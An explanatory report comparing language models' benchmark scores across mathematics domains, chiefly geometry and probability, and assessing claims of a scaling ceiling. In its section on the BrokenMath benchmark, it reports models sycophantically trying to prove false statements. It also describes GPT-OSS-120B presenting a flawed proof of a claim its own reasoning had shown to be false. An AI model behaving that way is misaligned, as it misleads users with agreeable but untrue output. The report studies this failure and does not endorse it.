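*MathNet*, from April 2026, reports the opposite result. It collected 1,595 official olympiad booklets from 47 countries and used language models to extract 30,676 problems and match them with their official solutions. The test set has 6,400 problems. Models that accept images receive any figures, and the others receive written descriptions of them. GPT-5 grades each response from 0 to 7 against the official solution, and a 6 or 7 counts as correct.

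The table gives the results, in percent, for seven of the fourteen models. The last two columns split these results by whether the problem has a figure.

| Model | Algebra | Number theory | Geometry | Discrete mathematics | All domains, no figure | All domains, with figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.7 | 82.2 | 74.6 | 75.6 | 76.7 | 85.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.7 | 73.3 | 67.0 | 64.0 | 67.8 | 80.4 |
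| GPT-5 | 80.3 | 73.6 | 61.1 | 65.3 | 68.6 | 72.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67.6 | 61.5 | 50.3 | 50.2 | 55.6 | 62.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.2 | 44.6 | 44.3 | 36.4 | 43.8 | 52.9 |
| GPT-5-nano | 53.9 | 49.6 | 32.4 | 34.6 | 45.1 | 30.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 46.1 | 39.5 | 31.2 | 27.3 | 35.4 | 39.7 |

In the table, GPT-5 scores 19 points lower on geometry than on algebra. The scores in the paper's text (79.4% for algebra and 56.3% for geometry) differ by 23 points, but the table is probably more up to date because its totals match the abstract.

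All fourteen models scored lower in geometry than in algebra. Six scored lowest in geometry, and the other eight scored lowest in discrete mathematics, which includes combinatorics and probability. The published error margins imply that there are about 2,500 geometry problems, so chance can't plausibly explain the gap between geometry and algebra.

The results most likely disagree because the two benchmarks reward different things. IMO-AnswerBench favours calculations of angles and lengths, while olympiad geometry problems more often require a proof, and on MathNet a correct answer with a poor argument can fail. Consistent with this explanation, MathArena's six public models scored near zero on the 2025 IMO's geometry proof.

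MathNet can't confirm the explanation, because it doesn't report separate scores for proofs and short answers. Its domains may also differ in difficulty.

The marking adds some uncertainty. On a separate set of 35 problems, language models gave GPT-5 87.1% and Gemini 3 Pro 73.2%, while human graders gave them 76.8% and 89.1%, which reverses their order. Some reference solutions may also be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, Asma has to identify 2,013 numbers in a game by asking about pairs of them, but the solution printed below belongs to a different problem and gives the answer 28 instead of 1,342. Such errors would widen the gap between algebra and geometry only if they were more common in geometry.

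### Do figures explain the gap on MathNet?

About a fifth of the MathNet test problems have a figure, and 12 of the 14 models did better on these than on the rest. Misreading diagrams may therefore not lower models' geometry scores much.

These results combine all domains, so they don't show directly how well models handle geometry figures. The error margins suggest that about 1,300 problems have figures. If all of these were geometry problems, GPT-5 would have solved 72% of the geometry problems with figures and only about 49% of those without. Its weakness at geometry would then be mainly in problems without figures.

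Problems with figures may be easier, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 64.2% on the Chinese-language problems and 96.6% on the Italian ones, so difficulty probably varies a lot between sources. Some countries may print more figures and also set easier problems.

Comparing two models on the same problems avoids this complication, and here figures do seem to matter. Gemini 3.1 Pro leads GPT-5 by 8 points on problems without figures and by 13 points on problems with them. Part of GPT-5's geometry gap may therefore come from reading figures less well, but GPT-5 could also be weaker at the kinds of geometry that usually come with a figure. GPT-5-nano, a smaller version of the model, scored 14 points lower on problems with figures, so figures may be an obstacle for it.

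### The same problem with and without its figure

A geometry problem can require a model to read a diagram, picture a configuration described in words, or prove a fact about it. Several studies in 2026 tested the same problems with and without their figures, which helps to separate these abilities.

*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) used 1,071 problems that take a single step to solve. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters got 55.7% right from the text alone when it wrote out its derivation. A vision model of the same size, which also received the figure, got 58.8%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The text-only model got 27.1% when it gave only an answer, so writing out a derivation helped far more than adding the figure. The text apparently contained most of what the models needed for these problems.

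Figures made a much larger difference in *FormalAnalyticGeo* (2026), which tested eight models on problems about circles and other curves in a coordinate system. Gemini 3 Flash had the best score with the image, 77.6%, and GPT-5.2 had the best score without it, 42.0%. On circle problems, Gemini 3 Flash's score fell from 85.3% to 33.0% without the image. A drop this large could mean that the models reason better with an image, or that some of the data appear only in the image, which would make the text-only problems impossible to solve.

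A figure can also help on one problem and hurt on another. *MIRROR* (2026) gives examples from a small Qwen vision model that received each problem in two versions, one with most of the information in the text and one with most of it in the diagram. In one example, the diagram made the problem's structure easier to see. In another, the model missed the diagram's marking of segments AP and AD as equal and chose the wrong answer.

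*TriGeoBench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested diagram reading more directly with problems from Chinese school examinations. Models received a figure and had to write code that redraws it in TikZ, a drawing language. Human judges accepted 73.7% of the figures from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 43.9% of those from GPT-5.4, even though more than 95% of each model's code ran without errors. These scores probably understate how well the models read diagrams, since a model may read a figure correctly and still make a mistake in drawing it.

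Wang and colleagues also had models solve the problems with different combinations of text, figure and correct, human-written TikZ code. The correct code seemed to help. But as they point out, the code can reveal the exact measurements used to draw the figure. The models may have benefited from these numbers rather than from a better understanding of the shape.

### Visual perception in late 2026

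The newest models have had little testing on geometry diagrams, but recent evidence shows how well they read other images. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs that have no steam rising from them or naming the colours of certain letters in a neon sign. A language model classified the wrong answers and attributed 73% of them to visual perception. The most common faults were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%).

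A model that misjudges positions or directions could easily misread a geometry diagram, and more reasoning might not help much. Kelly and colleagues compared Gemini 4 Carbon at low and high reasoning effort, using a score that requires a model to solve four versions of a task four times each. Higher effort raised this score by 42.4 points on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but by only 3.1 points on vision tasks.

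The 73% figure is a share of the errors, so it doesn't mean that the best models usually misread images. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of the tasks correctly on a single try. The share also depends on which tasks are in the test. Kelly and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one model had failed, and 58% of the final tasks include an image.

Models still make many errors on harder perception tests. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra ranked first outright in 11 of 21 visual abilities, but no model scored above 45.3% at recognising text in images or above 50.0% at visual reasoning. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) examined 8,573 failures by 24 models on intuitive visual tasks and attributed 53% of them to perception and only 5% to abstract reasoning. Neither result is a geometry score, but a model that misreads the labels in a diagram may solve the wrong problem.

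### Turning geometry into algebra

Many olympiad geometry problems have no figure, so contestants draw their own. Small models may have trouble working out a configuration from words alone. *NoReGeo* (2026) tested models on simple geometric facts with text only, with an image of the points, and with a complete drawing. They generally did best with the complete drawing. On one group of circle questions, a Qwen model scored 0% from text alone, while its vision version scored 99% with the drawing.

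But a model doesn't always need a picture, because coordinates can turn a geometry problem into algebra. For example, suppose AB is a diameter of a circle with centre O, and C is any other point on the circle. The task is to prove that angle ACB is 90°.

With coordinates, put O at (0, 0) and take the radius as the unit of length. Then A is (−1, 0), B is (1, 0), and C is (x, y) with x² + y² = 1. The arrow from C to A is (−1 − x, −y), and the arrow from C to B is (1 − x, −y). Two arrows are perpendicular if the product of their horizontal parts plus the product of their vertical parts is zero. Here, that sum is

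(−1 − x)(1 − x) + y² = x² + y² − 1

which is zero because C is on the circle.

The first step in the classical argument is to draw the line OC. The segments OA, OB and OC are all radii, so triangles AOC and BOC each have two equal sides and therefore two equal angles. Let these angles be α in triangle AOC and β in triangle BOC. The angles of triangle ABC are then α, β and α + β, which add up to 180°. So 2(α + β) = 180°, and the angle at C, which is α + β, is 90°.

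The classical proof depends on thinking to draw OC. The coordinate proof only requires the solver to translate each condition into an equation and simplify, which suits models that are good at algebra. In harder problems, the equations can become long, and a single slip can ruin the solution.

### Deep Think and AlphaGeometry

Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* (October 2025) found that most models solve school-competition geometry with coordinates. They usually get the right answer, but their solutions are often long and tedious to read. Google's Deep Think relied on coordinates much less. Google commissioned the evaluation, though Epoch AI kept editorial control.

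Its main example is a problem from the 2025 AIME. The parabola y = x² − 4 is rotated by 60° counterclockwise around the origin, and the task is to find where the original and the rotated parabola cross in the lower right quarter of the plane. Earlier models wrote down the equation of the rotated curve and substituted y = x² − 4, which gives

3x⁴ + 2√3x³ − 25x² − 6√3x + 40 = 0

They then solved this equation.

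A shorter solution uses the parabola's symmetry about the vertical axis, which means that rotating it by 60° has the same effect as reflecting it in the line y = −√3x. The reflection doesn't move points on this line, so the original and rotated parabolas meet it at the same points. The problem reduces to x² − 4 = −√3x, and the crossing point is x = (√19 − √3)/2, y = (3 − √57)/2. Deep Think kept its calculation simple by using a related fact, that a rotation doesn't change a point's distance from the origin.

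Epoch AI saw a similar contrast on the geometry problem of the 2025 IMO. OpenAI's gold-level model solved it entirely with coordinates, while Google's used mostly classical arguments, including several about cyclic quadrilaterals (four-sided figures whose corners all lie on one circle).

One possible reason is AlphaGeometry, an earlier Google system built only for classical geometry. It works in a special language instead of coordinates, with built-in concepts such as the cyclic quadrilateral, much like those in human olympiad solutions. Epoch AI suggested that Google may have used AlphaGeometry to generate training data for Deep Think, but knew of no explicit confirmation.

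Two problems are too few to show that the classical style leads to more correct answers. On IMO-AnswerBench, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think scored 83.0% in geometry, compared with 74.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. That was its largest gain in any domain, but Deep Think was run only once on 100 problems, so chance could explain much of the difference. OpenAI's success on the 2025 problem also shows that coordinates can be enough for an olympiad proof. The systems that got full marks at the 2026 IMO solved a geometry proof too, so the best models can handle at least some olympiad geometry problems.

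### Proving false statements

A model may produce a convincing geometry proof of something that isn't true. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) tested this in *BrokenMath* by asking models to prove false statements. They took problems from 2025 competitions, used GPT-5-mini to turn them into plausible but false theorems, and had an IMO medallist check the results. The original version of one geometry problem was to prove that four points lie on a circle. The altered version was to prove that they form a quadrilateral with a circle inside it that touches all four sides.

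The benchmark, first released in October 2025, now has 501 problems. The team removed three after finding that their altered statements were true or couldn't be proved false. A response counts as sycophantic if it tries to prove the false statement without identifying the error. A language model classified the responses, and its labels matched human labels on 95% of 240 test responses.

GPT-5 had the lowest rate of sycophantic responses of the eleven models, at 28.5%, and DeepSeek V3.1 had the highest, at 70.1%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 33.1%. Rates were markedly higher in geometry and combinatorics than in algebra and number theory. Petrov and colleagues suggest that models can check claims in algebra and number theory more easily by manipulating symbols. Geometry and combinatorics rely more on creative or visual reasoning, which may make it harder for a model to confidently reject a false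 claim.

Difficulty is another possible cause. On the problems that required a proof, GPT-5 accepted the false version 20.8% of the time if it had solved the original problem and 47.2% of the time if it hadn't. But difficulty alone probably can't explain the pattern across domains. Models were roughly as accurate on the original number theory problems as on those in geometry and combinatorics, yet they accepted fewer false statements in number theory.

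Petrov and colleagues also found a failure specific to geometry. Open models, whose reasoning is visible, often began with algebra that showed the claim was false. Their reasoning then suggested that a classical argument might still support the claim, and they produced a flawed one. In one example, GPT-OSS-120B was asked to prove that a line passes through the midpoint of a triangle's side. Its reasoning showed that the line passes through a different point, but its final answer still gave a flawed classical proof of the original claim.

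## Are language models weak at probability?

AI4Math found three domains hard for all models, and other tests support this finding least for probability. In two other comparisons, models did better in probability and statistics than in any other area. They still fail many problems where the obvious approach gives the wrong answer, which suggests a narrower weakness in setting up unfamiliar problems.

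### MathDuels

*MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which language models write problems for each other. Each of 19 models wrote five problems in each of six domains and revised them to make them harder. The other models then tried to solve them. Removing 11 faulty problems left 559.

On average, models solved 92.2% of the problems in probability and statistics, the highest rate of the six domains. The lowest was 82.5%, in discrete mathematics, which includes combinatorics. With about 95 problems per domain, the margin of error on this 9.7-point gap is at most about 9.5 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it.

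Xu and colleagues suggest that many of the probability problems were easy because they follow familiar templates. One example, written by Claude Opus 4.6, is to find the probability that the first king in a shuffled 52-card deck comes before the second queen, given that it comes before the first jack.

Only the order of the 12 kings, queens and jacks matters. By symmetry, the first king comes before the first jack with probability 1/2. Both conditions hold if the first of the 12 cards is a king, or if it is a queen and the next is a king. The probability of this is 4/12 + (4/12 × 4/11) = 5/11. Dividing by 1/2 gives 10/11. Every model solved this problem.

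By contrast, only 11 of 19 models solved a two-sentence problem, written by GPT-5.2, about colouring the corners of a 12-sided polygon. The solver has to find a good way to organise the count before any standard method applies.

The solve rates therefore depend on which problems models tend to write as well as on what they can solve. If models mostly write textbook-style probability problems, other models will probably solve them easily because those models learned from similar texts. Xu and colleagues warn against reading the results as a ranking of the fields by difficulty.

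The marking could also miss shared mistakes. GPT-5.4 checks a problem only if at least one solver disagrees with the author's answer, so if the author and all the solvers make the same mistake, the problem counts as solved by everyone. This could inflate the probability score in particular, because probability has many problems with a tempting wrong answer.

### The 2026 Korean university entrance exam

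An exam written by people avoids some of these problems. Pyeon, Heo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam*, tested 24 models on the mathematics section of South Korea's national university entrance exam, held on 13 November 2025.

To keep leaked problems out of the results, all 46 problems were typed up within two hours of the official release, and testing started immediately, using only models released before the exam. The exam is also very secure, since its writers spend about 40 days in isolation without electronic devices. The models may still have trained on similar problems from earlier years.

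The table shows the average scores as percentages of the available points. Students take the common part and choose one of the other three subjects, but the models took all of them.

| Subject | Problems | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Probability and statistics | 8 | 84.7 |
| Common mathematics | 22 | 83.9 |
| Geometry | 8 | 79.2 |
| Calculus | 8 | 77.7 |

The three optional subjects have the same mix of 2-, 3- and 4-point problems, so the exam's writers presumably meant them to be similarly difficult. But each subject is worth only 26 points, and probability leads geometry by only 1.4. One unusually hard 4-point problem could reverse the order. Pyeon and colleagues also had no results from human students to check whether the subjects were equally hard.

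The exam is therefore weak evidence that models find probability easier than geometry, but better evidence that school-level probability isn't a serious obstacle for them. The probability subject includes counting, so the models must have handled much of that too. GPT-5 Codex, the best model, solved all 46 problems.

### University-level probability

Models also do well on university textbook problems. *StatEval* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 1,000 questions from textbooks, exams and courses, with partial credit for incomplete solutions. The table gives the average scores, in percent, for seven of the eight.

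| Level | Probability | Statistics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate | 88.4 | 85.0 | 84.8 |
| Graduate | 86.8 | 84.5 | 85.9 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored much lower in probability than in statistics, but the averages leave it out because its published results contain an error. Its overall score of 90.7% is higher than both its undergraduate average (82.9%) and its graduate average (89.7%), which is impossible.

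These subjects are closely related to probability, so the results don't show how models perform on probability compared with algebra or geometry. They also provide little evidence about performance on research problems. On proofs from statistics and machine-learning journals, the best model, GPT-5.4, scored only 61.7%, but Lu and colleagues don't give a separate score for probability.

### How a small change of wording changes the answer

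A probability problem can be hard to set up even when the calculation is short. The solver has to decide which outcomes are possible (the sample space), how likely each one is, and which ones the given information rules out.

One example comes from a set of 20 problems in *Counterintuitive problems in discrete probability* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026). A greenhouse has 51 petunias and 50 orchids. A thief takes two plants at random and hides them in a bag, but Bob sees that one of them is a petunia. What is the probability that both are petunias?

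Suppose Bob saw one particular plant. The other is equally likely to be any of the remaining 100 plants, of which 50 are petunias, so the answer is 1/2, which matches the reference answer.

Now suppose Bob learned only that at least one of the two plants is a petunia. The thief could have taken 51 × 50/2 = 1,275 pairs of petunias, or 51 × 50 = 2,550 pairs with one petunia and one orchid. All these pairs are equally likely, so the probability that both plants are petunias is 1,275/3,825 = 1/3.

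The answers differ because someone who sees one plant at random is twice as likely to see a petunia when both plants are petunias as when only one is. The original wording, in which Bob saw that "one of the two plants was a petunia", could describe either situation. A model that answers 1/3 may have calculated correctly but understood the sentence differently.

Other problems mainly require counting. In one from the same set, 100 fair coins lie under numbered cups. Alice looks at them in order, while Bob looks at the odd-numbered coins first and then the even-numbered ones. Each looks at one coin per turn, and the first to see two heads wins.

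Every pattern of heads and tails is equally likely, so the problem is to count the patterns in which each player wins. After three turns, Alice has seen coins 1, 2 and 3, and Bob has seen coins 1, 3 and 5. Of the 16 patterns for these four coins, one makes Alice win on the third turn and two make Bob win. Repeating this count for every turn shows that Alice wins about 31% of the time, Bob wins about 42%, and they tie the rest. A model could fail this problem just by miscounting.

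### Textbook problems and counterintuitive problems

Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, gave these 20 counterintuitive problems and 50 standard textbook exercises to eight pairs of models, each pair having one model with step-by-step reasoning on and one with it off. Each model attempted every problem four times. Average accuracy was 96% on the textbook exercises and 59% on the counterintuitive problems. GPT-5.4 with reasoning scored highest on the counterintuitive problems, at 84%. Reasoning helped much more on these problems than on the textbook exercises.

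The difference is large, but 20 problems is a small sample, and some have debatable answers. In one problem, a random draw sets the maximum prize between 10 and 25 million, and a second draw sets the prize at a whole number up to that maximum. One envelope contains the prize and another contains half of it. Alice opens one, finds 8 million, and can switch to the other, which contains either 4 or 16 million.

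In the reference answer, switching gives Alice 8.06 million on average, a small gain. But the published solution allows only whole numbers of millions. If the maximum and the prize can be any whole number of currency units, which is a more natural reading, the average is about 7.93 million and switching is a small loss. A model that gave this answer may have lost credit. Each problem is worth five percentage points, so a few such cases would noticeably change the 59%.

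Other errors are harder to blame on the problems. One occurs on a variant of the Monty Hall problem. In the classic version, one of three doors hides a car and the other two hide goats. The contestant picks a door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat. Switching to the last door wins the car with probability 2/3. This is so counterintuitive that Paul Erdős reportedly didn't accept it until he saw a computer simulation (*Modeling the Monty Hall Decision Problem with Reaction Kinetics*, 2025).

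In the variant, the doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a valuable "golden" sheep, which the contestant wants. The host can't tell the sheep apart and always opens a door with a sheep, chosen at random. This time, the door reveals the ordinary sheep.

- If the contestant first picked the golden sheep, the host had to reveal the ordinary sheep.
- If the contestant first picked the car, the host revealed the ordinary sheep with probability 1/2.
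- If the contestant first picked the ordinary sheep, the host would have revealed the golden one, so this case is impossible.

The first case is therefore twice as likely as the second, and staying wins with probability 2/3. Several models still recommended switching, which is the right answer to the classic puzzle.

Avena and colleagues also tested models on classic paradoxes and on the same problems disguised with a different story. Nearly all the models scored almost perfectly on most of the classic versions, but accuracy fell by an average of more than 20% on the disguised ones. Some of the stronger models still recognised the original puzzle, so the drop may understate how much they rely on familiar wording.

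Suggesting a wrong answer in the prompt also reduced accuracy, by 11% relative to the original score. When the suggestion came with an incorrect argument written by another model, accuracy fell by 34%, and reasoning did not clearly help.

### Altered puzzles outside probability

Models make similar mistakes on puzzles that don't involve probability. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, slightly changed 97 well-known puzzles to make the answers obvious. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.6% on the originals and 74.2% on the easier versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 93.8% to 62.9%.

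One of these puzzles, about probability, describes Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about social justice. The original asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The first is more likely, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. In the altered version, the description includes the fact that Linda is active in the feminist movement, and the second option is only that she is active in it. That option is now certain, but OpenAI's o1 still chose the first and repeated the explanation for the original puzzle. The model had evidently learned the relevant rule of probability but applied it to the wrong question.

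Malek and colleagues also put 64 of the easier puzzles into new settings while keeping their logic. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 55% to 66%, and o3's from 75% to 80%. This suggests that the familiar text was part of the problem, but the selection of puzzles probably exaggerates the effect. The instructions for altering the puzzles were to keep changing them until large models failed. For the new settings, the team kept only versions that the model writing them could solve.

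Other studies found the same pattern. In *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), nine models averaged 84.9% on genuine riddles but 50.7% on similar-looking questions with no trick. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 25 logic puzzles and 149 altered versions of them. The models were nearly perfect on the originals but did significantly worse than people on the altered versions.

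### Counting, reading or probability itself

Difficulty with the rules of probability is the least likely explanation for low scores, at least in strong models. A model that couldn't use conditional probability would also do badly on textbook exercises, where average accuracy was 96%.

Weak counting is a more plausible cause of low probability scores on contest problems, such as those in SKYLENAGE, where the best probability score was 42.9%. MATH can't be used to test this explanation because it scores counting and probability together, and AI4Math has too few probability problems to settle it.

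Misreading explains some of the failures on altered puzzles, but not all of the errors on the counterintuitive problems. The golden sheep problem is clearly worded, and the solver has to work out how the host's behaviour affects the probabilities. This requires choosing the right sample space, a central skill in probability, so models seem somewhat weak at the subject itself. This weakness shows mainly when a problem resembles a familiar one but needs a different solution.

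None of these studies measured the three causes separately. A direct test would use several versions of each problem, including one that spells out the sample space and what the given information rules out, and one that asks only for the number of favourable outcomes. If spelling out the set-up raised a model's score, the difficulty would lie in reading the problem or setting it up. If the model also failed to count the favourable outcomes, counting would be at least part of the cause.

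## Do the gaps show a limit of scale and prompting?

The gaps on AI4Math don't show that larger models and standard prompts had stopped helping in geometry, combinatorics and probability. The study didn't compare models that differed only in size, and asking for step-by-step answers seemed to help most in two of the three domains. By late 2026, the best systems were solving nearly every problem on some much harder benchmarks, but those results don't show whether the gaps between domains have closed.

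### The ceiling claim

Peñaloza Perez and colleagues write in their conclusion that current models have "likely hit a ceiling with scale and standard prompting" in certain areas. They suggest that progress there may need new techniques, such as visual reasoning, formal logic tools or modules for particular domains. Earlier in the paper they claim less, saying that scaling and prompt engineering bring diminishing returns in these domains, which means that improvements get smaller but don't stop.

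To find out whether scores stop improving as models get larger, a tester would need models of the same kind in at least three sizes, because two points can't show a curve flattening out. Each domain would need enough problems to detect a real improvement. Nothing else, such as a limit on answer length, should be holding the scores down.

AI4Math met none of these conditions. Its closest comparison of model sizes is between GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Given only the problem in English, each model solved 11 of the 46 problems in the three hard domains. On the other 59 problems, GPT-4o solved 31 and GPT-4o mini solved 26. This fits the claim, since the larger model did better only where the problems were easier. But the screening against GPT-4o may have lowered its score, and a lead of five problems could easily be luck. The domains are also too small to show a moderate improvement reliably.

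Responses also had to fit within 2,500 tokens. Peñaloza Perez and colleagues considered this enough because human solutions usually took fewer than 800. But a reasoning model can use thousands of tokens before it reaches an answer, and if it hits the limit first, there is no answer to grade. The paper doesn't report how often models hit the limit. Epoch AI allows 1,000,000 tokens per problem on FrontierMath, counting both input and output, and makes the model submit an answer once it reaches 660,000.

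The cap probably didn't create the order of the domains, because geometry and probability were still the lowest two when the team reran the problems without it. But it may well have lowered the scores of reasoning models, so those scores could understate what models can do.

### Did asking for steps help?

AI4Math allows a small test of prompting, because every model attempted the problems with and without a request to explain the answer step by step. The table gives the six models' average English scores, assuming the English domain labels are right. Each row covers 84 to 96 answers.

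| Domain | Problem only, % | Step by step, % | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 33 | 41 | +7 |
| Combinatorics | 41 | 52 | +10 |
| Probability | 44 | 44 | 0 |
| Calculus | 59 | 53 | −5 |
| Mathematical logic | 63 | 64 | +1 |
| Number theory | 66 | 62 | −3 |
| Algebra | 76 | 76 | 0 |

The two largest gains from the request were in combinatorics and geometry, while the other five domains together lost seven correct answers. All six models solved more combinatorics problems with the request than without it. If prompting had reached a ceiling only in the hard domains, the request should have made no difference in those domains and helped in the others. Only probability fits that claim, because its score didn't change, but algebra's didn't change either.

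These changes could partly be luck, since each model had only one attempt per setting. Judging from the rerun, two identical runs would disagree on roughly 23% of the problems for GPT-4o and 7% for Grok-4. If the average disagreement across the six models is about 15% to 20%, chance would typically move a domain's total by about four answers. The gain of ten is more than twice that, but it is also the largest of seven changes, so it is only suggestive.

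The request is also a weak test of what prompting can do. Two of the six models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, already reason at length without it. Peñaloza Perez and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't try other prompting strategies, so their data could show at most that this one short sentence had stopped helping.

### Skywork-Math

Scale can also mean more training data. *Skywork-Math* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned three 7-billion-parameter models on up to 2.5 million synthetic problems and solutions written by GPT-4. The models are long out of date, but the study reports MATH scores for each subject as the training set grows. These are the scores, in percent, for Mistral-7B, the best of the three.

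| Subject | 7,500 examples | 1.0 million | 2.1 million | 2.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 21.7 | 65.4 | 66.7 | 70.9 |
| Prealgebra | 28.0 | 64.9 | 68.1 | 70.7 |
| Number theory | 8.9 | 44.4 | 43.7 | 49.4 |
| Counting and probability | 9.1 | 34.6 | 40.9 | 43.3 |
| Geometry | 9.2 | 35.5 | 38.0 | 41.8 |
| Precalculus | 3.9 | 23.8 | 26.2 | 30.8 |
| Intermediate algebra | 3.8 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 24.6 |

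Zeng and colleagues note that their models struggle with geometry, and suggest that geometric concepts may be hard for language models. But the low scores were still rising with more examples, so they don't show a limit. Between 1.0 and 2.5 million examples, one model gained 8.7 points in counting and probability, more than in any other subject, and 6.3 points in geometry, compared with 5.5 in algebra. The other two models show the same general rise, except that DeepSeekMath's score in counting and probability fell from 41.1% to 38.4% at the last step. That is a loss of about 13 problems, which could be chance.

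The experiment has limits. GPT-4 produced many of the training problems by rewriting problems from MATH's training set, so the models were trained for this particular test. GPT-4 also solved only about half of MATH, so perhaps half of the solutions they learned from contain errors. The last 0.4 million examples were deliberately harder, so the final column reflects a change in both the kind and amount of data.

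For different model sizes, Zeng and colleagues list only total MATH scores. Google's Minerva rose from 18.1% with 8 billion parameters to 27.6% with 62 billion and 33.6% with 540 billion. MetaMath, a fine-tuned open model, rose only from 22.4% with 13 billion to 22.6% with 70 billion. Xwin-Math rose from 44.9% to 52.8% over the same two sizes, so MetaMath's small gain can't have been due to a limit on what models with 70 billion parameters could do. It was more likely due to how its developers had trained it.

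### Point gaps and log-odds

Gaps in percentage points are harder to compare between weak and strong models. They have to shrink as scores approach 0% or 100%, even if one domain stays just as hard relative to the others.

Log-odds reduce this problem. If a model's accuracy is p, its odds of success are p/(1 − p). An accuracy of 50% gives odds of 1, 75% gives 3, and 99% gives 99. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and the log-odds gap between two domains is the logarithm of the ratio of their odds.

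Suppose a model's odds of solving a combinatorics problem are always a third of its odds elsewhere, a log-odds gap of 1.1. The gap in percentage points then depends on its score elsewhere. When it scores 75% elsewhere, it scores 50% in combinatorics, a gap of 25 points. When it scores 99% elsewhere, it scores 97.1% in combinatorics, a gap of about 2 points. When it scores 5% elsewhere, it scores 1.7% in combinatorics, a gap of about 3 points.

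The next table applies this to IMO-AnswerBench, using the scores in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*. It compares each model's combinatorics score with the mean of its scores in algebra, geometry and number theory.

| Model | Combinatorics, % | Mean of other three, % | Gap in points | Ratio of odds | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 20.0 | 23.1 | 3.1 | 1.2 | 0.18 |
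| DeepSeek V3 | 26.0 | 40.7 | 14.7 | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 40.0 | 67.7 | 27.7 | 3.1 | 1.14 |
| GPT-5 | 46.4 | 72.0 | 25.6 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 49.0 | 79.3 | 30.3 | 4.0 | 1.39 |
| Grok 4 | 55.9 | 78.8 | 22.9 | 2.9 | 1.08 |
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO gold) | 69.0 | 83.7 | 14.7 | 2.3 | 0.83 |

DeepSeek V3 and the gold-medal Deep Think have the same gap in points, but Deep Think's is larger in log-odds because its scores are closer to the maximum. Claude Opus 4 has a small gap by either measure, but this is hardly a strength because it did about equally badly in every domain.

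The gap falls by 43% in points but only 24% in log-odds from GPT-5 to Deep Think, the gold-medal system. Even the smaller fall is uncertain, because Deep Think attempted each of the 100 combinatorics problems only once, which leaves a margin of error of about 0.5 in its log-odds gap. The data therefore don't show whether the best system had started to close the gap. The size of the gap is also hard to interpret, because the combinatorics problems are harder on average than the algebra and geometry problems.

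OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think all scored between 43% and 49% on combinatorics, although their total scores ranged from 61% to 72%. Grok 4 had already scored above that combinatorics range, and the gold-medal system exceeded the range by 20 points, so the five scores don't show a ceiling just below 50%.

Skywork-Math's results also look different in log-odds. As the training set expanded, Mistral-7B's odds of a correct answer improved by a similar factor in algebra and geometry. Algebra's lead grew from 12 to 29 percentage points, but in log-odds it went from 1.00 to 1.22, a change small enough to be chance.

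### Reasoning training

Mathematics scores have improved through training as well as through size and prompting. Comparing DeepSeek V3 with R1 helps to isolate the effect of training, because both have 685 billion parameters but R1's developers trained it to reason at length. The two may also differ in other ways, depending on the versions tested.

On AI4Math in English, with only the problem in the prompt, V3 solved 19 of the 46 problems in the three hard domains and R1 solved 25. On the other 59 problems, V3 solved 47 and R1 solved 51. The study's own results therefore hint that the hard domains could improve without a larger model or a better prompt. This doesn't contradict the ceiling claim, which leaves room for new techniques, but the claim depends heavily on what counts as "standard".

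IMO-AnswerBench has far more problems and shows a much larger difference.

| Domain | DeepSeek V3, % | DeepSeek R1, % | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 35.0 | 73.0 | 38 | 1.61 |
| Algebra | 39.0 | 65.0 | 26 | 1.07 |
| Number theory | 48.0 | 65.0 | 17 | 0.70 |
| Combinatorics | 26.0 | 40.0 | 14 | 0.64 |

Geometry gained the most, which is evidence against the idea that geometry needs a spatial ability that language models lack, at least for problems whose answer is a length or an angle. Combinatorics gained the least, but only slightly less than number theory. Those two domains also have the hardest problems, so their smaller gains may be due more to difficulty than to subject matter.

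### Repeated attempts, tools and harnesses

A model that fails a problem once may still be able to solve it. With a 5% chance of success per attempt, it has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 100 research-level questions written by 49 mathematicians. Claude Opus 4.7 was right in only 15% of its 2,000 attempts, 20 per question, but it solved 44 of the questions at least once. GPT-5.5 was right in 52% of its attempts and solved 75 questions at least once.

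Counting a question as solved if any attempt is right is generous, because somebody who doesn't know the answer would still have to pick the right attempt. But it does show that one failed attempt is poor evidence that a model can't solve a question, and AI4Math recorded only one attempt for each setting.

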